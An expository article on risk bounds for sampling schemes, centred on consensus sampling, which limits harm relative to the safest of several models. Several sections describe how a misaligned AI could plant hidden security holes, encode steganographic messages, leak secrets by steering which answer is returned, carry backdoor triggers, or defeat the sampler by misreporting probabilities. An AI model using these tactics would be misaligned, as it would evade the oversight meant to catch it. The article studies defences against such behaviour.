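# Risk bounds for sampling from generative models: what a chosen threshold guarantees

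## Risk, thresholds and sampling schemes

A generative model produces text, images or other material by sampling, which means drawing at random from a probability distribution it has learned from data. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Dobriban (2025) explains in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that these models lack a guarantee of correctness or safety by default because they work by sampling. Switching off the randomness makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt, but that answer can still be wrong.

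A risk bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the probability that a sampling scheme returns a harmful answer. A sampling scheme is a procedure that draws candidate answers from one or more models and decides which of them, if any, to return. The operator can adjust the limit by choosing a numerical threshold in advance, but how much that threshold guarantees depends heavily on the scheme.

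### Output distributions and risk

For each prompt, a model assigns a probability p(y) to every complete answer y it could give. These probabilities add up to 1 and make up the model's output distribution.

A language model builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of storing this list. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether a wild berry is edible. The model assigns probability 0.6 to "Not" as the first token, 0.5 to "safe" as the next, and 0.9 to the marker that ends the answer. The answer "Not safe" then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Even an ordinary long answer has a tiny probability. If it has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its probability is about 7 in ten billion.

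Some schemes require these probabilities, which not every provider reveals. Dobriban uses "black box" for access to the answers alone and "gray box" for access that also includes their probabilities. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, call their method black-box, but it is gray-box in Dobriban's terms because it has to look up a candidate's probability under each of several models.

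The unsafe set, U, contains the answers that count as harmful. The model's risk on the prompt is the total probability of that set, p(U), which is the sum of p(y) over every y in U. If harm comes in degrees, the expected loss replaces p(U), with each answer's loss weighted by its probability. We don't necessarily have to write U down, because the proof by Kalai and colleagues holds for every possible unsafe set at once, including the right one.

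Risk in this sense is a property of the distribution, and one answer is weak evidence about it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and had a judge model mark the replies. Olmo-3-7B complied harmfully with 0.3% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely token at each step. In 10,000 random draws per request, it produced at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them. So for a fair number of requests, p(U) was small but above zero, and a test with one answer per request would have recorded a pass.

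### Drawing, rejecting and abstaining

Most of the schemes with relative guarantees use rejection sampling, a statistical technique for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. The scheme draws a candidate and accepts it with a probability that depends on the candidate. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. Safety schemes usually cap the number of rounds and abstain, returning no answer, if every round fails. The bounds count abstention as safe.

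In a toy case with three possible answers, one model proposes candidates and a second model, which the operator trusts more, serves as a reference. The sampler accepts a candidate with probability equal to the reference's probability for it divided by the proposing model's, or always if that ratio exceeds 1.

| Answer | Proposing model | Reference | Chance of acceptance | Returned in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
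| A | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C (unsafe) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With a single round, the scheme returns an answer 66% of the time and otherwise abstains, and the risk falls from 20% to 1%. The scheme only compares two probabilities, so it doesn't need to be told that C is unsafe. For the same reason, it rejects half the draws of B, which is harmless but which the reference rarely produces.

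A second round lowers abstention to about 12% and raises the risk to 1.34%. A third lowers abstention to about 4% and raises the risk to 1.46%.

The example also shows how to prove a bound on the risk. In any one round, the probability of outputting an answer is the smaller of its two probabilities, which is never more than its probability under the reference. Summing over the unsafe set shows that the risk of one round is at most the reference's risk, so the risk over T rounds is at most T times that. For three rounds the bound is 3%, while the true risk is 1.46%. The bound is loose because a later round takes place only if all the earlier ones ended in rejection.

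### Relative and calibrated bounds

A ceiling of this kind is a relative bound, meaning that risk is at most some factor times a reference risk. Consensus sampling draws from k models and favours answers that several of them could have given. Its reference risk is the average risk of the s safest models, and its factor is R, the maximum number of rounds.

The operator chooses R, but the ceiling on risk is R times the reference risk, and possibly nobody knows the reference risk. If the safest models misbehave once in a million answers, R = 10 gives a ceiling of one in 100,000. If they misbehave one time in five, the same R gives a ceiling of 200%, which guarantees nothing. Cutting R from 10 to 5 halves the ceiling, but an operator who doesn't know the reference risk still doesn't know what the ceiling is.

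*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a relative scheme for chatbots meant to stay on one subject. A capable general model proposes answers, and a small guide model, trained only on text from the permitted subject, provides the reference. The scheme accepts an answer y of N tokens if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(cN) times the guide's probability, G(y), where c is a set allowance per token. It abstains after T rejections. The probability of returning y is then at most 2^(cN) × T × G(y). The operator sets c and T, while training determines G(y). Because the guide does not take the prompt as input, no prompt can raise G(y).

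With a calibrated bound, the operator instead chooses the risk itself, a target level α such as 5%, and the guarantee is that average risk stays at or below α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard method. For a model that may abstain, the method uses a score for how risky each candidate looks, perhaps from a classifier, and returns only candidates that score below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using labelled examples, on the assumption that future cases are interchangeable with them.

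So the data determine the cut-off, which in turn sets the abstention rate. If the score separates harmful from harmless answers poorly, the cut-off drops until very few answers get through. With 1,000 labelled examples and losses between 0 and 1, the method can meet a target well below 0.1% only at its most cautious setting, which here means always abstaining. A relative bound has no such lower limit, and with a good enough reference it can reach one in a billion.

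The word "threshold" has two meanings in this literature. The "controllable risk threshold" in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which proposes a variant of consensus sampling, is a level of risk. In work on calibration, the threshold is normally the cut-off on the score, which the data determine.

### Questions to ask of a bound

Two bounds with the same number attached can differ in at least six ways.

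1. Which event does the bound cover? It may not be harm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate a monitor that can interrupt a model in mid-answer, and their main guarantee limits false alarms, the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags. On a set of red-teaming conversations (people deliberately trying to provoke harmful replies) false alarms stayed within the limit, while the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful cases. The same method can limit missed detections, but the operator has to ask for that. A subtler gap separates one bad answer from the whole unsafe set. Emde and colleagues reckon that a service with 10 requests a second which can tolerate one forbidden answer a year needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Their certificate limits each forbidden answer separately, though, so for a list of 1,000 such answers the guaranteed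 total could be 1,000 times larger.

2. Relative to what? A target of 5% can stand alone. A factor of 5 cannot, and somebody has to argue separately that the reference risk is low.

3. Over which prompts? The bounds for consensus sampling and VALID hold for each prompt taken singly, hostile ones included. A calibrated bound is an average over a mix of prompts, within which risk can vary enormously. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender at 5 × 10⁻¹². The worst of 25 innocent rewordings brought it to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

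4. For how many answers? Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk of n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the risk of one query. At 1% each, a hundred queries have a 63% chance of yielding at least one bad answer.

5. With what confidence? A calibrated threshold depends on which examples happened to land in the calibration set. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues controls risk on average over such draws. In one of their tests, on marking tumours in images, the target was 10% and the mean risk over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average met the target, and plenty of single splits must have missed it (some of the scatter is noise from the 781 test images). Schirmer and colleagues set this beside a stricter kind of control, in which the risk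 is below the target for all but a fraction δ of calibration draws. The stricter kind costs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Consensus sampling needs no δ, because it computes with the models' actual probabilities and estimates nothing from a sample.

6. How often does the scheme abstain? A scheme that always abstains satisfies every bound on harm. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which describes a method for deleting doubtful claims from the answers of vision-language models, a response that has lost all its claims counts as zero loss. This is the common convention, and it means that silence lowers the measured risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes the case for a guarantee on the answers that users actually receive. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) has a bound of that form: with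 probability at least 1 − δ, the average error among returned answers is at most α.

### What "below 1%" can mean

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety layer for AI agents that operate phone apps. The layer scores each proposed action, such as a tap or a typed message. It lets actions that score below a calibrated threshold through and holds back the rest for a confirmation, a rethink or a stop. Feng and colleagues write that setting α = 0.01 ensures that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

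Their formula supports a weaker claim. The loss it controls is 1 when the layer executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise, so every blocked action counts as zero in the average. The 1% is therefore a share of all proposed actions. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions and the layer lets 1,000 through. The bound then permits 100 harmful actions, which is 10% of those executed. If the layer had let 9,500 through, the same 100 would be just over 1% of those executed, close to their share of all proposed actions. A user needs the abstention rate to tell which of these situations applies.

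The 1% limit is also an average over all proposals, so if payments make up 2% of them, half of the proposed payments could go through and do harm without exceeding it. If a typical task takes 20 proposed actions, up to a fifth of tasks could include a harmful one. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so the threshold on a particular phone may have a true risk above 1%. A user who wants at most 1% harm among executed actions, for 95% of calibration sets, needs a different theorem, closer to the one in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. That user can expect the agent to stop and ask more often.

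## Consensus sampling: tying risk to the safest models

Calibrating a threshold requires examples labelled as harmful or harmless. For some harms nobody can supply these labels, because even an expert can't tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. Kalai and colleagues devised consensus sampling for such harms in a paper of November 2025, revised in 2026. The method bounds risk relative to the safest models in a group, and the operator doesn't have to know which models those are.

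### Harms that inspection cannot find

In a talk on the method, Adam Kalai of OpenAI gave two examples. In the first, a user asks a misaligned AI system (one whose aims differ from its users') for a program, and the system writes one that works and looks fine but contains a deliberate security hole. In the second, a user asks for a picture of a cat and gets a good one, but its pixels also encode dangerous instructions for anyone who knows how to read them. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

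Neither harm can be reliably detected, and this can be proved. For code, the proof is related to the halting problem. No algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program will ever do some forbidden thing. Reviewers still find many security holes, but no filter can catch every one. For steganography, the argument comes from cryptography. There are many natural ways to draw a cat, and a sender who shares a secret key with the recipient can choose among them so that the choice encodes a message. Without the key, no person or filter can feasibly tell the resulting picture from an ordinary one.

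The models' probabilities contain information that the picture lacks. Many generative models can calculate how likely they were to produce a particular picture, which a person can't do for their own drawing. Suppose the hidden message is 20 bits long. An ordinary model's picture decodes to that message by chance about once in 2²⁰ draws, or one in a million, while a model that is hiding the message produces such a picture every time. The total probability of pictures that carry the message is therefore about a million times higher under the second model. Anyone who can query both models can see a gap that large without the key.

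A gap doesn't prove that anything is wrong. One model's output may contain a hidden message, or the other model may just never draw tabby cats. Consensus sampling treats any answer as suspect if too few models would plausibly have given it, whether or not the answer is harmful.

### The algorithm

The operator supplies k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and the maximum number of rounds R. Each round has three steps.

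1. Pick one of the k models at random, with equal chances, and draw an answer y from it. This amounts to drawing from the uniform mixture, the plain average of the k output distributions.
2. Compute the probability of y under every one of the k models, and sort these k numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Return y with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest numbers divided by the mean of all k.

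If all R rounds end in rejection, the scheme abstains.

The ratio in step 3 can't exceed 1, since the average of the smallest few numbers in a list is never more than the average of the whole list. It is close to 1 when the models assign y similar probabilities, and close to 0 when a few models assign y a much higher probability than the rest do. With three models and s = 2, an answer with probabilities 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9 has a 0.3% chance of acceptance. Because the procedure uses only the probabilities, it applies to code or images as readily as to text.

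Sorting the probabilities is an idea from robust statistics. A statistician who distrusts a few extreme measurements may report the median instead of the average, because no single outlier can move the median far. Similarly, one could take the median of the k probabilities for each answer, then rescale the medians so that they add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues begin with this construction and prove that it is safe if a majority of the models are safe and give similar answers. But they know of no efficient way to sample from it, and its bound depends on how much the safe models overlap, which nobody can compute without knowing which models are safe. Consensus sampling also discounts the largest probabilities, but it avoids both difficulties because it can abstain.

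Consensus sampling requires a modest amount of computation. Each round takes one generation and k probability look-ups. Scoring a finished answer is much faster than generating one because a language model can process all the answer's tokens at once. With three models and R = 10, a request needs at most 10 generations and 30 look-ups.

With two models and s = 1, the chance that a round returns y is the smaller of the two probabilities the models assign to y. The earlier toy case, with a proposing model and a trusted reference, gave the same result, but the operator had to say which model was the reference. Consensus sampling treats the two models the same, and its bound holds relative to whichever turns out to be safer.

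### An example with three answers

In one example, a prompt has only three possible answers, a, b and u, of which u is unsafe. Two of the three models are safe, and the operator sets s = 2 and R = 3.

| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Unsafe model | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.3667 | 0.2500 | 68.2% |
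| b | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.3327 | 0.2495 | 75.0% |
| u | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.3007 | 0.0010 | 0.3% |

An operator who picked a model at random and returned its answer would get u 30% of the time. The consensus sampler also draws u in 30% of its rounds, but it accepts only one in 300 of those draws.

The chance that a round returns a particular answer is the mean of all three models' probabilities for it times the chance of acceptance. This equals the mean of the two smallest probabilities. Summing over the answers gives Z = 0.2500 + 0.2495 + 0.0010 = 0.5005, the probability that a round returns anything. All three rounds fail with probability (1 − 0.5005)³, or about 12.5%. The other 87.5% of the time, the scheme returns an answer, which is u with probability 0.001 / 0.5005, or about 0.2%. The overall risk is therefore about 0.00175. The safe models have an average risk of 0.001,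 so the bound is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003, well above the scheme's risk.

Changing R shows how loose the bound can be.

| R | Abstention | Risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.95% | 0.0010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 24.95% | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 12.46% | 0.0017 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.0020 | 0.010 |

With one round the bound is exact. With more rounds the bound keeps growing with R, but the risk levels off at about 0.002, because u makes up 0.2% of the returned answers however many rounds there are. In general the risk can't exceed the reference risk divided by Z. An operator can estimate Z for a given prompt by running the sampler repeatedly and counting how often a round succeeds. If Z is about a half, the risk is at most about twice the reference risk, even with R set at 10.

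A saboteur in control of the third model could make the scheme abstain more often but could barely make it more harmful. The obvious move would be to put all the model's probability on u. Z then falls to 0.4505, abstention rises from 12.5% to 16.6%, and the risk rises from 0.00175 to 0.00185.

A wrong value of s is much more dangerous. Suppose the second safe model is actually a copy of the unsafe one, so that only one of the three is safe while s is still 2. The two smallest probabilities for u are now 0.001 and 0.9. The scheme returns u 74% of the time, compared with 60% for picking a model at random, because consensus among mostly unsafe models amplifies the outputs they agree on. The theorem still holds, but the average risk of the two safest models is now 0.45, and three times that is more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

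Setting s = 1 would have kept the risk down to 0.0027, but the sampler would have abstained 73% of the time. Both figures are the same if the second model was safe all along. In that case, s = 1 is slightly riskier than s = 2 (0.0027 against 0.00175), because each round is equally likely to return u under either setting but the sampler goes through more rounds with s = 1. Both risks are within the bound of 0.003.

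### Why the bound holds

The proof extends the argument for a single trusted reference so that it covers k models. For an answer y, m(y) is the mean of the probabilities that all k models assign to y, and g(y) is the mean of the s smallest.

1. One round draws y with probability m(y) and accepts it with probability g(y) / m(y). So it returns y with probability g(y), because m(y) cancels. However much probability an unsafe model piles onto an answer, the extra draws meet a lower chance of acceptance that offsets them exactly.

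2. A second round takes place only if the first ended in rejection, which has probability 1 − Z, a third only if the first two did, and so on. The probability that the whole scheme returns y is therefore g(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + … + (1 − Z)^(R−1)]. The bracket has R terms and none is larger than 1, so the total is at most R × g(y).

3. Choose any s of the k models. Their mean probability for y is at least g(y), since no s numbers from the list can average less than the s smallest. So the scheme returns y with probability at most R times the mean probability that these s models give it.

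4. Add this up over every y in the unsafe set U. The left side becomes the scheme's risk, and the right side becomes R times the average risk of the chosen models. The inequality is true for any choice of s models, so it is true for the s with the lowest risk on U.

The models with the smallest probabilities can change from one answer to the next. In the example, the two smallest probabilities for a come from the unsafe model and one safe model, while for u they come from the two safe models. The argument still holds because step 3 compares g(y) with the same group of models for every answer.

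U appears only in the last step, so the bound holds for every unsafe set at once. The safest models can differ for each kind of harm. Of three models, one might be prone to planting bugs in code and another to hiding messages. With s = 2, the risk of each fault stays low because two models lack it, even though only one of the three lacks both.

The same steps work for any fixed prompt, including a hostile one. But a hostile prompt can raise the safe models' risk, which also raises the upper bound on risk.

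The proof also places no limits on the remaining k − s models, which can be far more intelligent than the safe ones, work together, and have complete information about how the sampler works. Kalai presents this as a main attraction of the approach, which aims to stay secure against an adversary with superior computing power and intelligence.

The only thing such an adversary must not be able to do is misreport probabilities. Suppose the unsafe model in the example draws u 90% of the time but reports a probability of 0.001 for it. All three reported values for u are then equal, so the chance of acceptance is 1 and a single round returns u 30% of the time. Operators are protected against this if they run the models on their own hardware and sample from the same probabilities that they look up, but those who buy access from a provider have to trust the provider's figures. Models that write out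 hidden reasoning before they answer present another problem, because the probability of the final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute exactly in practice.

### The precedent in copyright

Bounding each answer's probability separately and then summing over the bad answers predates consensus sampling. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) used this method to limit the chance that a model reproduces a work from its training data.

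A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work C, its output distribution is within k bits of that of a "safe" model trained without access to C. (This k is unrelated to the number of models in consensus sampling.) In the strictest version, no answer is more than 2^k times as probable as it is under the safe model. Summing over all answers substantially similar to C gives the event bound: the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce such an answer. A factor of R in consensus sampling corresponds to log₂ R bits here, so R = 8 corresponds to 3 bits.

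Vyas and colleagues also give a way to build such a model. They split the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half. One of the two models is therefore trained without any given work. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, after adding many copies of two pictures that stood in for copyrighted works. A model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, and each half-model reproduced only the one in its own half. Their algorithm then combined the two half-models into one model with a guarantee against copying either picture.

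In the copyright setting, the person who splits the data knows that one of the models had no access to the work, so that model's chance of reproducing a long passage by luck shrinks exponentially with the passage's length. If that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an allowance of 10 bits raises it to at most 2⁻⁹⁰. Consensus sampling inherits the inequality, but no comparable way of splitting the data exists for deception or dangerous advice, so the operator has to assume that s of the models are safe. In his talk, Kalai says that he has no answer to where the good models come from and that this needs other research.

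### How much an unsafe model can leak

Even when the risk on each unsafe set is low, an unsafe model that contains secret information might leak it by influencing which harmless answer comes out. Kalai and colleagues prove that a single answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits in this way, which is 2 bits for R = 3 and about 3.5 bits for R = 10.

The argument uses simulation, a standard method in cryptography. To show that a party has little influence, one describes a second procedure in which its influence is obviously small, then proves that the two procedures have the same output distribution.

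The second procedure samples only from the s safe models. It draws R answers independently from their uniform mixture and considers them in order. The probability of accepting an answer is the sum of its s smallest probabilities across all the models, divided by the sum of its probabilities under the safe models. The procedure outputs the first answer it accepts, or abstains if it accepts none. Running it requires knowing which models are safe and the probability of each sampled answer under every model.

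At each position in the row, the safe mixture produces y with probability equal to the mean of y's s safe probabilities. Multiplying this by the editor's chance of accepting y gives the mean of y's s smallest probabilities, which is g(y), the same as in a real round. In the three-answer example, the safe mixture produces a with probability 0.55 and the editor accepts it with probability 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%. The product is 0.25, as in the table. Since every round matches the real algorithm, the final output distributions match too.

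The unsafe models affect this second procedure only through the editor's choice among R + 1 options. The editor can publish one of the R answers or publish nothing. The bound comes from the log₂(R + 1) bits needed to specify one of these options. Abstention counts as an option because an observer can learn something from it too.

Suppose an unsafe model has access to a four-digit PIN that the safe models don't, with every PIN equally likely. Someone who has seen no answer guesses it with probability 1 in 10,000. With R = 3, reading one answer raises that probability to at most 4 in 10,000, even if the reader and the unsafe model share a code set up beforehand. Leaks can add up over many answers, so the bound protects a long-lived secret less well than one exposed to a single answer.

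The precise statement applies to a fixed prompt and uses mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. When the prompt varies and may be related to the secret, even a perfectly safe answer can reveal a lot. For example, a summary of a confidential letter necessarily reveals part of the letter. For this case, Kalai and colleagues use maximal leakage, a measure based on how much an observer's chance of guessing correctly can rise. They show that the leakage exceeds what the safe models would have revealed anyway by, again, at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

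The simulation also gives a second, perhaps more intuitive proof of the risk bound. The scheme can output an unsafe answer only if at least one of the R answers in the row is unsafe. The safe models generated all R answers, so the chance that at least one is unsafe is at most R times the average risk of those models.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks

A backdoor is a fault that somebody plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an ordinary model to ignore its safety training. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to protect better against backdoors than against jailbreaks because of the reference risk.

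If an attacker plants a backdoor in one model, the trigger phrase doesn't change the other models' risk. To defeat the scheme, the attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the k models. With five models and s = 3, that means at least three models, possibly at three different companies.

Some jailbreaks, however, work on many models regardless of who trained them. Such a prompt raises the risk of all k models together, so none can serve as a good reference. Kalai guesses in his talk that today's models have perhaps a 5% chance of being jailbroken. Ten times that is 50%, which he says is not very useful. The paper concludes that the models themselves would have to resist jailbreaks better before the method could help much.

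Vyas and colleagues discuss a close parallel in their work on copyright, where the prompt is "print the following text" followed by an entire protected work. Even a model that wasn't trained on the work will print it, so their definition is satisfied and the bound rules nothing out. They consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor, which nobody would blame on the software. In a jailbreak, a safe model likewise does what the prompt asks, but the result is the harm the operator wanted to prevent.

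How well the method protects against flawed code depends on which flaws count as unsafe. Kalai suggests that an aligned model should be exponentially unlikely to write unsafe code. That is plausible for a specific sabotage, such as a hidden password that only the attacker knows, but much less plausible for ordinary carelessness, because well-meaning programmers often write exploitable bugs. Suppose 5% of the safe models' programs contain an exploitable bug. In the simulation, the unsafe model influences which of R programs from the safe models is published, and with R = 10 there is a 40% chance that at least one of them has the bug. An unsafe model could therefore do real damage without writing any code itself, by favouring the safe models' buggy programs.

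Backdoors are the more promising case, but even there low risk may require frequent abstention. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models to begin nearly every answer with a planted word, "Eagle:" for one and "Topaz:" for the other. Because the planted words differed, each model could serve as the safe reference for the other's fault. Consensus sampling returned no answer with a planted word, but only because it abstained on all 64 requests.

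## Overlap and abstention: when the bound leaves an answer

Suppose two models never give the same answer. With s = 1, every candidate from one model has probability zero under the other, so the consensus sampler rejects every draw and always abstains. Its risk is therefore zero, which satisfies the bound. The proof of the risk bound doesn't assume that the models resemble each other, but users get answers only if they do, and for long texts they often don't.

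### How often the scheme abstains

As before, g(y) is the mean of the s smallest probabilities for an answer y. Z is the sum of g(y) over all answers, which is the probability that one round returns an answer. The rounds are independent, so the abstention rate, the probability that all R rounds fail, is (1 − Z)^R.

When Z is small, reducing the chance of abstention to 50% takes about 0.69 / Z rounds. That is about 69 rounds for Z = 0.01 and 6,900 for Z = 0.0001. Each extra round also raises the upper bound on risk.

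Z depends on all k models, including any that an adversary controls. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a lower limit on Z that depends only on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any safe model assigns to each answer. It ranges from 0, when the models have no answer in common, to 1, when they are identical. In the earlier three-answer example, the two safe models overlap by 0.500 + 0.399 + 0.001 = 0.9.

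If more than half of the k models are safe, Z is at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s. With k = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the abstention rate after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This limit is about 35% for 10 rounds and 12% for 20.

Of the k models, k − s are unsafe. Because the safe models are in the majority, we can choose a group of k − s + 1 of them, which leaves only s − 1 models outside the group. For any answer y, at least one of the s models with the smallest probabilities must therefore be in the group, so the group's minimum for y is no larger than the s-th smallest probability overall. Since g(y) is an average of s probabilities, including the s-th smallest, it is at least the group's minimum divided by s. Summing over all answers gives the result.

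The argument uses only k − s + 1 of the safe models. If four of five models are safe, it's enough for two of those four to overlap well.

Z can equal the limit. In the three-answer example, the limit is 0.9 / 2 = 0.45, and Z reaches it if the unsafe model puts all its probability on a fourth answer that the safe models never give.

Without a safe majority, the unsafe models can block every answer by assigning zero probability to everything the safe models produce. The s smallest probabilities are then all zero for every answer, so the sampler always abstains, though the risk bound still holds.

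### Why no other scheme can do better

Kalai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no other scheme can get more answers out of the same models at the same risk. The worst case here covers both which s models are safe and which answers are harmful, since the operator knows neither.

If a scheme guarantees a risk factor F whichever s models are safe, the guarantee must hold for each answer y even when the safe models are the s that give y the smallest probabilities. Those probabilities have mean g(y), so the scheme can return y with probability at most F × g(y). Summing this bound over all answers shows that the scheme returns an answer with probability at most F × Z. A scheme that never abstains returns an answer with probability 1, so F must be at least 1/Z. For a scheme that abstains half the time, F must be at least 0.5/Z.

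Consensus sampling meets this limit exactly. Its true worst-case factor is (1 − abstention rate) / Z, which is usually less than R. On the same models, any scheme that lowers either the abstention rate or this factor must raise the other. The same limit applies to attempts to remove abstention, such as the variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*.

Answering every request multiplies the risk bound by 2 when Z = 0.5 and by 10,000 when Z = 0.0001. No rearrangement of the algorithm can avoid this increase. An operator can do better only with information that the theorem leaves out, such as knowing which model to trust or having a filter that recognises the harm.

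The copyright algorithm of Vyas and colleagues is the case with two models and s = 1. It draws answers in proportion to the smaller of the two probabilities and never abstains. Its factor is 1 divided by the overlap. In their example, each model prints its own memorised work half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both models share. The overlap is 0.5, so the factor is 2, and the combined model never prints either work. The models can therefore differ considerably without weakening the bound much.

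### What length does to overlap

Small differences between models add up over a long text. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of how similar two distributions are, shows how fast. It is the sum, over all answers, of the square root of the product of the answer's probabilities under the two distributions. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answer in common.

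The coefficient is useful here for two reasons. The overlap never exceeds it, because the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. And if a text consists of independent tokens, the coefficient for the whole text is the product of the coefficients for the tokens.

Suppose the coefficient is 0.99 for each token. Two models have about this coefficient if one splits 50:50 between two equally good words and the other splits 64:36. Over 500 tokens, the overlap is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. With k = 2 and s = 1, Z equals the overlap.

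| Length in tokens | Overlap, at most | Rounds needed for 50% abstention, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | about 105 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | about 16,000 |

To answer even half of requests for 500 tokens of English text (less than 400 words), the operator has to set R at about 105, which limits the risk to about 105 times the safer model's.

Kalai and colleagues reply to this calculation by pointing out that real tokens aren't independent. A good language model adapts to what it has already written. If the first half of an answer follows some punctuation convention, the model will probably stick to it, even if it would rarely have chosen that convention itself. Two models that favor different conventions then differ only at the point where the convention is first chosen. If only 20 of the 500 tokens involve a real difference of this size, the coefficient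 for the whole text is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so overlap is no obstacle.

The number of such choices in a typical answer has to be measured, and the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that experiments by Vyas and colleagues found little overlap in long generations, even between models trained by identical methods.

### Experiments by Kalai and colleagues

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling in two settings where the safe sources overlap heavily by design. The first used strings of 64 random bits, with k = 3 and s = 2. One safe source made each bit 1 with probability 0.5, and the other with probability 0.52. The unsafe source also produced random bits, except at m positions, selected with a secret key, where it placed an m-bit message. A string counted as unsafe if those positions contained the message. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination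 of m (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) and R (1 to 5).

As the theory predicts, the sampler suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, and abstention fell as R rose. A one-bit message appears in half of all random strings, so its presence is not grounds for rejection, and the formulas imply that about 70% of the returned strings contain it. For a 16-bit message, the share is roughly one in 30,000. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87, so the formulas give an abstention rate for long messages of about 56% with one round and 6% with five.

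The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, so it can also compute a picture's probability. Kalai and colleagues wrote 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and invented a 20-digit credit card number for each. Two of the three sources were ordinary Janus-Pro-7B. The third used a published steganographic method to hide the 67-bit number in its pictures. A decoder with the key recovered the full number from all 150 pictures from this source.

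| Method | Abstention (95% interval) | Pictures with a hidden number (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

Finding no unsafe pictures in only 30 prompts is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 12%. The theory gives a much lower figure here because the ordinary model is extremely unlikely to produce the steganographic pictures.

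The setup made success nearly certain. Kalai and colleagues call the adversary deliberately simple. For a given prompt and key, it assigned probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to any other. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was 1. An ordinary picture then has probabilities p, p and 0 under the three sources, and the sampler accepts it three times out of four. Since the sampler draws an ordinary picture two thirds of the time, Z is one half, and the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fit the observed rates. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works on real image probabilities but provides no evidence about overlap between separately trained models.

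### Whole-answer consensus on fine-tuned models

Narang and colleagues provide some of that evidence. They study fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, when some of the data may have hidden faults. They fine-tune one copy of a model on each source of data and compare ways of combining the copies. One of their baselines is consensus sampling over complete answers. On the models with the planted words "Eagle:" and "Topaz:", it abstained on every request after up to 64 attempts each.

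A more informative test used panels of four models, all trained to classify short spoken-style commands and answer in a fixed format. One to three models in each panel were also trained on bad medical advice, and the rest on sound advice for the same questions. With s = 1 and R = 20, consensus sampling returned 321 to 326 of 360 classifications, depending on the panel. On open-ended medical questions, it returned two answers out of 80 for one panel and one out of 80 for each of the others.

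The contrast fits the calculation about length, but it also reflects differences in the medical advice that Narang and colleagues trained the models to give. With s = 1, an answer needs a reasonable probability under all four models, so a badly trained model can block good advice just as a well-trained one can block bad advice.

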